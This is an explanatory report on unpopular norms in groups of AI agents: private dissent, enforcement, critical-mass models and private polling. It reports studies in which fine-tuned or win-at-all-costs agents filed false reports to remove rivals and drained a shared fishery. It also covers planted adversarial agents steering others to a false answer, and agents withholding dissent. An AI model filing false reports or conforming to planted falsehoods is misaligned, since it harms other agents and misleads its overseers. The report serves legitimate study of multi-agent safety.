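# Institutions that bring out private dissent in societies of AI agents

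## Norms that agents enforce but do not endorse

An AI agent, in the current sense, is a language model that has a role and a memory and can act and exchange messages with other agents. Developers increasingly run agents in groups that discuss a task, divide the work and check each other's results. Some of a group's rules come from the people who wrote the prompts, and others grow out of repeated interaction. In principle, a group can keep applying a rule that most of its members would drop if asked individually.

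In a hypothetical case, eight agents write software and review one another's changes. By custom, the author of each change must add a sign-off line, "checked for compliance", that no person or program ever reads. Reviewers give a lower rating to any author who omits the line, and the scheduler sends fewer tasks to agents with low ratings. When asked in a separate conversation, any of the eight says the line is useless, but back in the group it still gives a lower rating to the next author who omits it.

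The sign-off rule is a norm, a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow. Much of this literature follows the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri in separating two kinds of expectation: empirical ones concern how people usually behave, and normative ones concern how they should behave. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, privately asked language-model agents about both after each round of a public goods game, in which players pay into a common pot that the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. By the last rounds, the agents agreed more closely on the typical contribution than on the acceptable one in every version of the experiment that included the questions.

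Enforcement means imposing a cost on a member who breaks a norm, such as a rebuke, a bad rating or exclusion. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes a sanction as a signal of what is normative to everyone who sees it or hears of it. Each time a reviewer marks down work for a missing line, the other agents get more evidence that the reviewer cares about the line, though in the invented case the reviewer does not.

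An agent's private attitude toward a norm is what it says about the norm, or represents internally, when no other agent can see. An unpopular norm is one that most members follow and enforce but privately reject.

### False beliefs about others, false statements about oneself

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members privately reject a norm but wrongly think that most of the others accept it. Preference falsification occurs when social pressure leads a member to state a preference that it does not hold. The economist Timur Kuran used preference falsification to explain why the Shah's government in Iran and the Communist regimes of Eastern Europe lost their support so abruptly. People had been hiding their dislike for fear of the consequences, and they stopped once they saw how many others had been hiding it too.

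Bicchieri approaches norm change through pluralistic ignorance and argues that accurate statistics about behaviour will not correct it, because people are also wrong about what others approve of. Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, compare pluralistic ignorance with preference falsification and find that the literature often conflates them. When the term was first used in 1931, pluralistic ignorance meant a mistaken belief about how common a behaviour is. Students who overestimate how much their classmates drink may have no view on whether students should drink that much, and so no preference to falsify. Bicchieri's version requires people to reject the norm privately, and Ross and Wang point out that such people must be falsifying their preferences, although she does not use the term. Research on language-model agents has mostly adopted the version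 that includes private rejection.

Falsification and ignorance about what is normal can each occur without the other. Suppose the eight reviewers have all read one another's complaints about the sign-off line, but the rating software penalises any reviewer who lets an omission pass. They all still enforce the rule, and a published poll would tell them nothing new because they already know one another's views. Suppose instead that the agents add the line only because every earlier change in their memory has one. They may have badly misjudged the group without ever misstating a view. Ross and Wang also expect that falsification tends to collapse suddenly, while ignorance about what is normal tends to wear away slowly.

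Neither term covers an agent that has come to accept the norm. Kuran allowed that people who keep voicing a view they dislike sometimes end up holding it, so the gap between their public and private views closes by itself. A reviewer converted in this way marks authors down in good faith and has no dissent for a poll to uncover.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, tried to tell silence from conversion in teams of agents working on questions with a known answer. They looked at every round in which an agent's previous private answer differed from the majority it could see. If the agent then stated the majority's answer, the round counted as withholding. If its private answer had moved to the majority in the same round, the round counted as internalisation too. In their mathematical model, a correct minority can win over the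 team only while the withholding rate stays below

c* = γ / (γ + a),

where a is the rate at which withholding agents internalise what they state, and γ is the net rate at which agents that meet open dissent correct themselves. As a falls to zero, c* rises to one, so a team that hides its dissent but never internalises the majority view can still recover. The result does lean on an answer key. γ is positive only if agents that reconsider tend towards the right answer, and it is not obvious what plays that part when the question is whether to keep a sign-off line.

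Private opinion can also change before public opinion does, so public support for a claim can understate private support. *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studied ten-agent discussions of a factual question in which up to three adversarial agents kept asserting a false answer. With three adversaries, the remaining agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of the turns in which they had encountered the claim, but endorsed it openly in only 19.7%.

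### What "private attitude" can mean for a language model

A person who hides an opinion presumably has one, but it is less clear whether a language model has private opinions. Researchers use four proxies for them: the agent's answer in isolation, its answer in a hidden channel, its written reasoning, and its activations (the numbers the model computes while it runs).

An answer in isolation comes from a separate call that the other agents never see. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, asked agents for their true view before the discussion, with no group history. Huang and colleagues asked after every round and left the last five rounds of conversation in the agent's context. In their study, 0.2% of agents gave the false answer before any discussion and 60.5% did after sixteen rounds with three adversaries, although the models were the same and only the conversation in their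 memory had changed. The sign-off line should ideally include answers from both before and after discussion, since a gap between them might be a sign of conversion.

A hidden channel is a part of an agent's ordinary reply that the software does not pass on to other agents. In the team discussions that Mansuri and colleagues ran, for example, agents replied in a fixed format and their teammates saw only the lines marked PUBLIC and SHARE. An agent that writes its private line next to its public one may make the two match. Written reasoning, the text that many models produce before answering, can be incomplete. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) searched such text for signs that agents were abusing a reporting system, and they regard what they found as an underestimate because agents need not put their reasoning into words.

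An agent's activations can contradict its stated answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) gave models two-step questions, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, and had scripted peers insist on a wrong answer without anyone naming the country. In three of four models, agents that gave in to the peers still represented the original country, which ranked among the top 100 candidate words more often than an unrelated country did, by margins of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.24. In the fourth model, the margin was a negligible 0.03. Ni and Zou call what they read from the activations a represented premise and decline to call it a belief.

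So the proxies can disagree, and no one has shown which of them deserves priority. Mansuri and colleagues do not claim that the private answer is what the model believes. Ross and Wang, writing about people, give a reason not to expect a single right answer. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that beliefs and preferences are patterns observers attribute to a person based on how that person responds across many situations, and that no brain scan, however good, could simply read them off. On this view, an agent that calls the line useless when alone and essential in review has two dispositions, and "private attitude" refers to the first.

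Asking agents for private reports can also change how they act. When Muralidharan and colleagues fed each agent's private reports back into its later decisions, average contributions rose in all four model families, by 0.58 to 1.39 points on a ten-point scale.

### Enforcement among agents

Agents penalise one another when a system lets them. Ye and Steinhardt built three simulations: marketing agents competing for votes on social media, chatbot services competing for users, and fishing firms sharing a lake. The prompts gave every agent a set of norms, which the researchers adapted from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for fisheries. Any agent could report another for a violation. In the simplest version, a single report removed the target, which then earned nothing for the rest of the fifteen rounds.

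Half of the agents in each run were compliant, and half were bad actors. Some bad actors were models that the researchers had fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, neither related to the simulations; others had prompts telling them to win at all costs or, in stronger versions, to misuse the reports. The fine-tuned agents broke the norms far more often than compliant ones. In the social media and chatbot environments, they also filed false reports against competitors, and compliant agents disappeared nearly as fast as violators. In the fishery, they reported mostly accurately, presumably because a rival who overfishes harms everyone, including the reporter. Agents with the win-at-all-costs prompt filed false reports even there, which emptied the fishery within three rounds.

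Ye and Steinhardt then tried several repairs. The most dependable one weights each report by its author's record. With v valid and f false reports to its name, an agent has the reputation

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where k sets how much more a false report counts than a valid one. A newcomer starts at 2/3. The system checks an accused agent only when the reputations of its accusers add up to at least 2/3, and each further false report costs its author more than the last. On a scale where 1 means no better than removing agents at random, this rule scored 2.76 against fine-tuned agents in the social media environment, and the simplest version scored 1.33. It came first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of environment and adversary.

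The finding most relevant to unpopular norms is that Ye and Steinhardt's fine-tuned agents reported others for breaking norms that the reporters kept breaking themselves. A report is therefore weak evidence that the reporter endorses the norm. But these norms were sensible, and the study did not measure what the agents thought of them.

Agents also enforce norms in less controlled settings. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, posts with risky instructions were more likely to draw replies enforcing a norm (*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, 2026). *MoltNet* (2026), a study of the same network, reports on 60 communities that discussed an intrusive posting protocol but had not succumbed to it. Half of them complained about it. Agents will also pay to punish. In the public goods game of *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), those that join a sanctioning institution can spend one of their own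 tokens on each unit of reward or punishment.

A group can also settle on a position that its members would not choose alone, with no punishment involved. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 agents that each supported one of two opinions. At every step the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it everyone else's opinion and asked it to choose. Across nine models and a hundred pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion nearly always followed one curve:

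P(m) = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1].

Here m is the lead of the first opinion, from −1 to 1, β is the pull of the majority and h is the model's own leaning. When β is above 1 and h is small enough, the group can settle on either opinion, including the one the model leans against. Suppose, for illustration, that β is 2 and h is 0.2. An agent facing an evenly divided group then picks the first opinion about 69% of the time, but a group that starts almost unanimous for the second stays there, with roughly 94% support. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met these conditions for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% did for ChatGPT. In one such group, 35 planted agents that never changed their opinion tipped the other 50 towards it, and the 50 stayed that way after the researchers removed the planted agents.

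These agents only stated opinions. They had no memory and no way to penalise anyone. The study explains how a group can become locked into an opinion, but it does not cover who would punish a defector.

### Agreement is not punishment

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which agents punish others over a norm they privately reject, although papers on agent societies come out so quickly that one may have been missed. The available evidence concerns public agreement. YS gave 16 of 20 agents a private objection to a group policy, and in all eight models most of the objectors sounded neutral or supportive once the discussion began. But YS scored only statements about the policy, and the agents could not downgrade or exclude one another.

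The closest result on punishment comes from Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*. Their GPT-4o agents could pay $2 to take $6 from a player who had refused to share. The agents punished significantly less often when they knew that no one would find out, though substantial punishment remained, so some of the punishment depended on others finding out. But the experiment gave the agents no reason to reject the norm of sharing, so it does not show agents enforcing a norm they dislike.

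Agents that agree with a norm in public may not punish those who break it. If the eight reviewers praised the sign-off line but never marked anyone down, the first author to forget it would face no penalty. When agents do punish, they do not reliably target those who break the norm. In the public goods games of *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents punished higher contributors more, except for a 32-billion-parameter model, which punished low contributors instead.

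A direct test of whether agents enforce norms they do not endorse looks feasible. The agents in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) already choose whom to punish, update a personal normative belief and vote on a community norm. An experimenter would need to start such a group with a norm that most members reject and record who punishes violators.

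Five mechanisms could expose an unpopular norm or help to end it. The simplest is a private question, which gets one agent's view in a separate call. If the agent might change its answer to fit the group, reading its activations is an alternative. A secret vote counts the agents' attitudes without revealing who holds which. Publishing that count corrects second-order beliefs (beliefs about what the others privately think), and so works against pluralistic ignorance. It does little for a reviewer that already knows the others share its view but would lose rating points by being the first to stop enforcing the norm. Such a reviewer needs a way to commit jointly, through a promise that binds only once enough others have made it too.

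## Why an unpopular norm holds, and what has to change for it to break

Suppose the sign-off rule governs a larger group of 100 reviewers. In private, 80 of them oppose the line and 20 sincerely value it. An opponent has two options: it can go on adding the line and marking down authors who omit it, or it can openly do neither. Dropping the norm saves effort, which is worth b = 3 rating points to an opponent. But some of the other 99 agents will mark it down for this. If all of them do, it loses S = 10 points, and if only a share q of them do, it expects to lose S × q. An opponent therefore drops the norm only if

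S × q < b, that is, if q < b/S = 0.3.

The 20 supporters keep enforcing the norm no matter what the others do. All of these numbers are invented, and for a given number of supporters, only the ratio of b to S affects the result.

This group has two stable states. In the first, all 100 agents enforce the norm, so q = 1. An opponent that drops the norm gains 3 points and loses 10, so none does. In the second, the 80 opponents have dropped the norm and only the 20 supporters still enforce it. Each opponent faces 20 punishers among the other 99 agents, so q is about 0.2 and an opponent loses about 2 points by dissenting. Dissenting still gains it 3 points, so it has no reason to return to the norm. Private attitudes are the same in both states. Each opponent would be about one point better off in the second state, but no opponent can move the group there by dropping the norm alone.

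Once everyone enforces a norm, it can hold even if nobody believes in it, because no one gains by being the only deviant. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) noted this in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, which simulates a population under social pressure.

The model assumes that an opponent of the norm punishes others for as long as it complies with the norm itself. A real agent might add the line but ignore other authors' omissions. Centola and colleagues argue that people who comply only for approval worry that others will see through them, so they punish deviants to look like true believers. Groups may also punish members who fail to punish, as rating software does if it penalises lenient reviewers. Some laboratory evidence supports the first explanation, at least in people. *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (Cashman, 2026) cites a 2009 study by Willer, Kuwabara and Macy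 in which people who had conformed under pressure later criticised a lone dissenter in public.

### How many have to move together

If k opponents drop the norm at the same moment, 100 − k agents still enforce it, and each of the k faces a share (100 − k)/99 of punishers. The move pays for them if

(100 − k)/99 < b/S, that is, if k > 100 − 99 × b/S.

With b/S = 0.3, k must exceed 70.3, so the critical mass is 71. If 71 opponents move, each gains 3 points and loses 2.93, but if only 70 move, each loses 3.03 and would have done better by not moving. Once 71 have moved, the other nine opponents each face 28 punishers, so they move too.

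YS describes pluralistic ignorance as both persistent and fragile, and the model shows both properties to some degree. The norm can last indefinitely if its opponents reconsider it one at a time, but it collapses at once if 71 of them act together.

If the penalty S falls from 10 to 4, perhaps because of a cap on how much a bad rating can cost, the ratio b/S rises to 0.75 and the critical mass falls to 26, although no agent has changed its mind about the line. Limiting how often each agent can punish has a similar effect. Suppose S stays at 10 but each enforcer can mark down at most ten dissenters per round. If 26 opponents dissent, the remaining 74 enforcers can issue 740 bad ratings, or about 28 per dissenter, which costs each one 2.9 points, so 26 are again enough. Cashman argues that among people, too, retaliation against any one person may weaken when many speak at once.

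The model assumes that each additional punisher adds the same small penalty. In the simplest reporting system that Ye and Steinhardt tested, however, one report was enough to remove an agent. Under that rule, a single sincere supporter of the norm could remove every dissenter it reported, so opponents would not be safe however many of them moved together.

The opponents in the model are also identical, which makes the norm all or nothing. If they varied more, a few might dissent early and start a cascade, in which each open dissenter makes others more willing to dissent openly. But a cascade can stall. Cashman imagines a public letter with one signature and four more potential signers. The first will sign if doing so brings the letter to two names, the second if it brings the letter to three, and the last two only if the letter would have five. The first two sign, making three names. Neither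 of the last two signs, because one more signature would make only four, though both would be content if they both signed and the letter had five.

Real agents also wouldn't switch at a sharp threshold. YS cites work that found the chance of a language-model agent conforming follows an S-shaped curve, rising steadily around a threshold. In a group of such agents, the norm would probably break somewhere in a range of numbers that includes 71.

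### Knowing that others object

Suppose someone polls the reviewers and tells each of them that 80 of the 100 object to the line. Every opponent now knows it is in the majority, but it needs to know how many agents will punish it, which the poll did not measure.

Suppose each opponent guesses that half of the other 79 opponents will stop punishing. That leaves about 40 opponents and 20 supporters still punishing, so q is about 0.6 and an opponent that dropped the norm would lose 6 points to gain 3. All 80 opponents reason this way, so they all keep following the norm. An opponent that sees everyone still enforcing it in the next round may then expect fewer than half to stop.

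For the move to pay, an opponent has to expect at least 70 of the other 79 to stop. That requirement depends heavily on the penalty:

| Penalty if everyone punishes (S) | Opponents who must move together | Share of the other opponents that each must expect to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 81, which is more than there are | none is enough |
| 10 | 71 | 89% |
| 6 | 51 | 63% |
| 4 | 26 | 32% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% |

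At S = 4, opponents who guess that half will stop have an expected loss of 2.4 points, which is more than low enough for all 80 of them to drop the norm. So the same poll, read in the same way, ends the norm in one group and has no effect in the other.

How the result reaches the agents also matters. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If each reviewer gets the poll result in a private message, all of them know it, but none knows whether the others do. An opponent may reasonably think that the others don't know the result and will keep punishing. Posting the result in a channel that every reviewer reads, and that every reviewer knows the others read, removes that doubt. For language-model agents, this means that the result has to be in every agent's context, and every agent needs some reason to think that it is in the others' contexts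 too.

Even so, common knowledge that 80 agents object does not make anyone stop enforcing the norm. If each opponent still expects the rest to punish, each is right to keep enforcing, and their enforcement confirms the expectation. Cashman observes that everyone in an organisation may know that many colleagues privately oppose a practice, yet no one is willing to be the first to criticise it publicly. The opponents need common knowledge that enough of them will stop enforcing the norm, which is harder to produce than common knowledge of what they think.

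Publishing opinion can still help by lowering the penalty, an effect the model leaves out. Cashman suggests that managers might hesitate to discipline critics of a policy once they learn how unpopular it is among the staff. If the 20 supporters reacted like that, S would fall and so would the critical mass.

### Where a misperception comes from and how long it lasts

The 100-agent model starts with the norm already in force, so it cannot explain how the norm took hold. To study this, Centola and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents, fewer than 1% of whom believed in the norm and none of whom enforced it at first. When every agent could see all the others, the few believers could not put enough pressure on even the least committed sceptics, and the norm never caught on. When agents saw only their eight nearest neighbours and the believers were close together, nearby sceptics came under enough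 pressure to comply and then to enforce the norm. This put pressure on their own neighbours, and enforcement spread through almost the whole population. By then the believers no longer had to enforce the norm themselves.

Cascades became rarer when Centola and colleagues replaced some local ties with ties to random agents, and they stopped once more than about a tenth of the ties were random. Random ties gave each agent a more representative sample of the population. This suggests that a group in which each agent reads only a few others is more likely to acquire an unpopular norm. Letting agents see more of the group is better at preventing such a norm than at removing it, because universal enforcement, once established, remains stable even in a fully connected group.

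*Growing Unpopular Norms* (Merdes, 2017) describes a simulation with no punishment. Merdes objected that the surveys of real unpopular norms offered no evidence of insincere punishment, and set out to show that limited information is enough to produce such norms. Each agent has a private preference, drawn at random from a scale of 1 to 11, and picks a visible behaviour on the same scale. The first 40 agents follow their preferences. Each later agent links to ten existing ones, favouring those that already have many links, and adopts the median of their behaviours and its own preference. No agent revises its choice.

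In one run of about 1,000 agents, behaviour clustered tightly at a point 0.73 away from the average preference because of which agents happened to come first. Across runs, the preferences of the best-connected 5% of agents accounted for about half of the variation in the resulting norm, compared with 8% for the average preference of the whole population. Each newcomer gives its own preference some weight, so the norm slowly moves towards the average preference. It can move even more slowly if newcomers consult more agents, because their own preferences then count for less.

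As a remedy, Merdes added one central agent that everyone could see. When its behaviour matched the true average preference of 6, norms clustered much more closely around that average. When its behaviour was at 8, it pulled norms upwards. It was only one of the 11 agents that each newcomer consulted, but it had already influenced the other ten, which partly explains its effect. Accurate information works in Merdes's model because agents have no penalty to fear, whereas in the 100-agent model it can leave everyone's behaviour unchanged. Even in Merdes's model, only newcomers benefit, because established agents never reconsider. A system that keeps adding agents, each of which learns the customs from its predecessors' logs, resembles Merdes's simulation if no agent is penalised for departing from those customs.

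Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, let private attitudes change as well. Their agents can support a new norm (x = 1), support the old one (x = −1) or stay silent (x = 0), and they choose whichever gives the highest value of

u = Bx − c|x| + k₁xy + k₂xz.

B is the benefit of the new norm, and c is the cost of saying anything. The agent's private attitude is y, and z is its estimate of the average attitude, both on a scale from −1 (favoring the old norm) to 1 (favoring the new one). The weight k₁ is how much the agent cares about acting on its own view, and k₂ is how much it cares about fitting in. After each choice, y and z shift at different rates.

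Suppose an agent mildly favours the new norm (y = 0.5) but thinks the others firmly oppose it (z = −0.8). B and c are both 0.2, as in the illustrated simulations, and k₁ is 0.3. If k₂ is 0.6, supporting the new norm is worth −0.33, supporting the old one −0.07 and silence 0, so the agent stays silent. If k₂ is 1, supporting the old norm is worth 0.25, so the agent falsifies its preference. If the agent then learns that the others actually favour the new norm (z = 0.5), with k₂ still at 1, supporting that norm is worth 0.65 and the agent does so at once. It doesn't need to know whether anyone else will act on the same information, whereas that uncertainty stops the opponents in the 100-agent model.

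In simulations with 10,000 agents, misperception of the average attitude rose to a peak, then declined, and by step 25,000 had vanished along with preference falsification. Misperception could appear even when nobody lied or kept silent, because beliefs about others changed more slowly than attitudes. The old norm sometimes survived, but by then its followers believed in it. Misperception may not always fade, however. In the main simulations by Gavrilets and colleagues, everyone could observe the whole population, but in their trials with networks, local misperceptions could last. *The evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (2024) models another way it can last, in which individuals overcome their ignorance by the end of one meeting and fall back into it at the next.

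In Gavrilets and colleagues' model, how fast a norm changes depends on cultural tightness. In tight cultures, which have strict norms and punish dissent, people care more about fitting in and revise their views slowly. Misperception of others' views is lower there but lasts longer, while in loose cultures it peaks early and high. For loose cultures, Gavrilets and colleagues recommend stressing the benefits of the new norm and publishing accurate polls or pledges, since people's beliefs about others lag behind. For tight cultures, they recommend making it safer to speak, through anonymity or legal protection.

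The second remedy, lowering c, can backfire because c is the cost of speaking for either side. If c falls to zero for the silent agent in the worked case, with k₂ = 0.6, supporting the old norm is worth 0.13 and supporting the new one −0.13, so an agent that privately opposes the old norm starts to support it publicly. Real anonymity would presumably also weaken the pressure to fit in, which would lower k₂.

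Neither published model uses data from AI agents, and Gavrilets and colleagues describe the link between tightness and their model's other parameters as stylised. Groups of agents might go through the process much faster than people. If a person has five to ten chances a day to recycle, 500 steps of the model take 50 to 100 days. An AI reviewer that handles 50 changes a day would complete the same number of steps in ten days.

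### Five diagnoses

The right remedy depends on what holds the norm in place. To find that out, it would help to ask each agent what it thinks of the norm, how many of the others it thinks agree, and what it would do if a given number of them stopped enforcing it.

Sometimes most agents object to a norm, but most of them guess that few others do. The remedy is to publish the true count. In the 100-agent model, an opponent that thinks only ten others object expects at least 89 punishers, so it will keep complying until it learns that more agents object. Publishing the count helps most when the opponents would never have punished anyone. Centola and colleagues call this imaginary enforcement pressure, in which people wrongly expect that everyone who complies will also punish. In that case, only the 20 supporters would mark down the first reviewer to omit the line. That reviewer would lose about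 2 points, and a single open omission could be enough to show the other opponents that few agents punish. It is therefore worth publishing how many agents would punish as well as how many object.

Agents may guess each other's views correctly and still all enforce the norm, because nobody wants to move first. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) distinguishes this problem from pluralistic ignorance, since it can arise even when nobody is wrong about the others' views. The opponents need to commit together, for instance through pledges that take effect only when 71 have signed.

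Joint action can also fail if a sincere minority punishes harshly enough. At S = 15, all 80 opponents could drop the norm together and each would still lose 3.03 points to the 20 supporters. At S = 10, 30 sincere supporters would have the same effect. Either a lower penalty or secrecy can solve this. With 20 supporters, cutting S from 15 to 10 makes a critical mass possible again. Secrecy makes punishment less likely. Even at S = 20, if supporters notice only half of all omissions, each opponent can expect to lose about 2 points once all 80 have dropped the norm. But an agent that drops the norm in secret doesn't show the others that dropping it is safe.

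A fourth possibility is that most agents, asked alone, say that they value the line, so there is no hidden dissent to expose. An operator who still wants to remove it has to give the agents reasons to think differently or take it out of their instructions. Some of these agents may once have been opponents. In the 100-agent model, ten conversions are enough to make the norm unbreakable at S = 10, because they raise the number of sincere supporters to 30. Centola and colleagues found that conversion weakened the norm. Their converts no longer had anything to prove, so they stopped punishing others. Pressure on the remaining sceptics dropped, and eventually two-thirds of the population refused to comply. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about whether converts punish others, and nobody seems to have tested this with language-model agents.

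Finally, the agents may have no stable private attitude. Their answers may depend on the wording of the question or on what they have just read, as with the agents in Huang and colleagues' study, whose private answers shifted greatly over sixteen rounds of discussion. A count of 80 opponents is then unreliable. The critical mass is 71, so if one in eight of those opponents would answer differently next time, a joint move would fall short and leave those who made it exposed. It would be better to ask again before any joint move, with different wording and at different points in the agents' work.

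## Asking agents in private

An organiser (the person or program that runs the agents) polls the 100 reviewers about the sign-off line by asking each of them a question and hiding the reply from the others. The result can depend on seemingly minor details, such as how much of the group's conversation an agent can reread while it answers.

### Running the poll

The organiser asks each agent in a separate call, and the reply goes only to the organiser. The reply should also stay out of the agent's own memory, because agents may act on their private answers if they reread them, as the players did in Muralidharan and colleagues' public goods game.

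Agents are easier to question than people in one respect. Copies of the same model usually differ only in the text they receive, so an organiser who saves that text can question an agent as it was at any earlier moment. Huang and colleagues did this in their study of planted falsehoods, rebuilding the agents' inputs from saved logs. They confirmed on 8,840 randomly chosen questions that the rebuilt text matched the original exactly. They could then ask the same agents new questions without rerunning any conversation.

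The organiser next decides what context to give each agent in the private call. A call without group history, like those of YS, captures the view an agent brings to the group. Huang and colleagues kept the recent conversation, marked the agent's own messages "You", and added a short description of its character. Mansuri and colleagues used the same input for the private and public answers, so that the main difference was who would see the reply. In their teams, agents told to answer honestly withheld dissent less often than agents told to value cohesion. If the reviewers' prompt tells them to value cohesion and the private call omits this, an objection could come from either the privacy or the missing instruction.

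Small parts of the context can matter too. In *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024), agents with assigned national identities debated international politics. The agent that opened a debate sometimes abandoned its earlier private answer after reading only who the other participants were. In *Think-Before-Speak* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), agents in a simulated town hall meeting kept private notes on the mood of the room. Those that remembered the discussion as a running summary recorded more pressure to stay silent than those that remembered the latest messages. A poll of the reviewers should therefore give every reviewer the same kind of memory.

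The wording should leave both answers open, for example: "Should authors have to add the sign-off line? Answer yes, no or no view." Half of the agents could get the reverse, "Should authors be free to leave out the sign-off line?", in case the model tends to say yes. The effect of wording varies by model. Huang and colleagues first asked agents to answer from their knowledge and the discussion, and later asked for the answer they themselves believed. The share of Gemma 4 agents that gave the planted false answer fell from 69.8% to 54.8%, while for Mistral's model it hardly changed (66.4% and 66.9%).

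A model can also give different replies to the same prompt. If an agent objects to the line in 80% of its replies, a single question will miss its objection one time in five. If the organiser asks five times and takes the majority answer, the error rate drops to about 6%. Asking repeatedly also helps distinguish an agent that nearly always objects from one that is evenly split. Baltaji and colleagues found that 15.6% of the private answers agents gave after a debate matched neither their own earlier answer nor anything any agent had said in the debate. The figure was 8.9% after discussions in which the prompt asked for collaboration. Their model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is old, but the finding is a reason not to rely on one reply.

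Asking each agent again does not make the agents independent. If all 100 reviewers run on the same model and have read similar logs, a quirk in how the model understands "compliance" could affect every answer, so 80 objections might be closer to one opinion counted 80 times. The count still describes the group that would have to stop enforcing the norm, but it is weaker evidence that the line is useless than 80 objections from independent reviewers would be.

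Free-text answers need a judge, usually another model. Huang and colleagues' judge sorted private answers into true, false, mixed and uncertain, and they counted only the clearly false ones as false. When they had a model from a different developer relabel 200 answers, its agreement with the first judge was 87.5% after weighting to match the full set. At that rate, the judges would disagree on 12 or 13 of 100 reviewers, more than the nine that separate 80 opponents from the critical mass of 71. Fixed options such as "yes" and "no" avoid most of this problem because a program can read them directly.

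The tally should list objections, endorsements, "no view" and failed replies separately. If 60 agents object, 20 endorse the line and 20 have no view, an organiser could truthfully announce that 75% of those with an opinion object. But the 60 objectors are too few for a joint move, which needs 71 agents in the 100-agent model.

### What agents think the others think

A tally shows whether most agents reject the norm. To learn whether they know they are in the majority, the organiser also needs to ask each agent what share of the other reviewers would say, if asked alone, that authors should have to add the line. In pluralistic ignorance, fewer than half of the agents endorse the line, but more than half estimate that most of the others do.

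The two answers can combine in several ways. The figures here are invented:

| Share that endorse the line in private | Average estimate of the share of others that do | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85% | Pluralistic ignorance |
| 20% | 25% | The agents know that most object, and something else, such as a penalty, keeps the norm in place |
| 80% | 80% | The norm is popular |
| 80% | 30% | Most agents accept the norm and wrongly think that the others reject it |

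The organiser should look at each opponent's estimate, because an average can hide a split. Suppose 40 of the 80 opponents think that 10% of the others endorse the line, and the other 40 think that 90% do. Their average estimate is 50%, though none of them made an estimate near that. If the organiser published the tally, the second 40 would learn something important, but the first 40 would learn very little.

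The organiser should put the two questions in separate calls, because an agent that has just written that the line is useless might adjust its estimate of the others to fit. The second question also has to specify whether it is about what the others do, what they say in the group or what they think in private, since these can all differ. Several studies have used similar questions with agents, but none of those covered here included one about how many of the others privately endorse a norm.

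Huang and colleagues came closest. They asked agents both for their own answers and for the answer the group had settled on. Of the agents that said the group had settled on the false answer, 13.7% gave the true answer as their own. Of the agents whose own answer was false, 7.6% did not say that the group had settled on it. So at least some agents can distinguish their own view from the group's when answering. But the second question was about the group's position in the discussion, and agents may know that position while misjudging what the others think in private.

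In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents play a public goods game and predict, in each round, what share of their wealth the other players would contribute on average. When two of the ten players were programmed to always give everything, the agents' predictions shifted about five percentage points downwards relative to the true average. Agents can therefore misjudge a group because they are pessimistic about the other players, even if no one is hiding a view. An organiser could first test the second question on a group whose private answers are already known, to see how far off the model's estimates usually are.

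### When the private answer has already changed

All of this assumes that the agents still hold their original view in private, but many of those in Huang and colleagues' discussions did not. Each discussion had ten agents and lasted 16 rounds. Every agent spoke once per round, in an order that changed each time. Zero, one or three of the ten were planted agents, whose prompts told them to argue confidently for a particular false answer. For example, when the question was who wrote the novel *The Kraken Wakes* (John Wyndham), the planted agents argued for Muriel Spark. The other agents had ordinary roles such as historian or engineer, and no one warned them about the planted ones.

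The researchers used 143 questions from three public collections and six models, all small or open enough to run cheaply in large numbers. They kept only questions that a separate model often answered correctly and almost never answered with the planted falsehood. They collected the private answers and had a judge model label each ordinary agent's public messages as endorsing the false claim, rejecting it, hedging, ignoring it or being unrelated to it.

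Without planted agents, 0.6% of the ordinary agents ended on the false answer. One planted agent raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. With three, the ordinary agents gave a false answer in private on 51.6% of the turns that came after a planted agent's message, but openly endorsed the falsehood on only 19.7%. When their private answer was false, they endorsed the claim openly on 34.3% of turns, ignored it on 36.6%, hedged on 21.2% and rejected it on 7.4%. When their private answer was still true, they endorsed the claim on only 2.3% of turns, so there was little conformity of the usual kind, in which an agent agrees aloud and disagrees in private. But they rejected the claim on only 61.9% of those turns, so they often did not defend the truth either.

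Part of this gap could have come from timing. The private question came after the round, so an agent might have changed its answer after reading a persuasive message that followed its own. Huang and colleagues therefore compared what the first speakers in a round said with their private answers from before the round, and what the last speakers said with their private answers from after it. No other message came between the two measurements, and the results were much the same. They also tested whether agents were only reporting what the group had said. Agents kept 86.4% of their false answers when asked what they themselves believed and explicitly reminded that they could disagree with the discussion. Hiding which earlier messages were the agent's own made almost no difference.

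The ordinary agents helped the false claim spread. The chance that an agent without the false answer adopted it during a round rose from 9%, when no other ordinary agent held it, to 66% when five or more did. Agents that conceded in public were also more likely to change their private answer afterwards. Among agents that held the true answer and spoke first in a round, 27.8% of those that endorsed the false claim held it in private after the round, compared with 1.8% of those that corrected it. Huang and colleagues note that it would take a controlled experiment to show that conceding caused the change.

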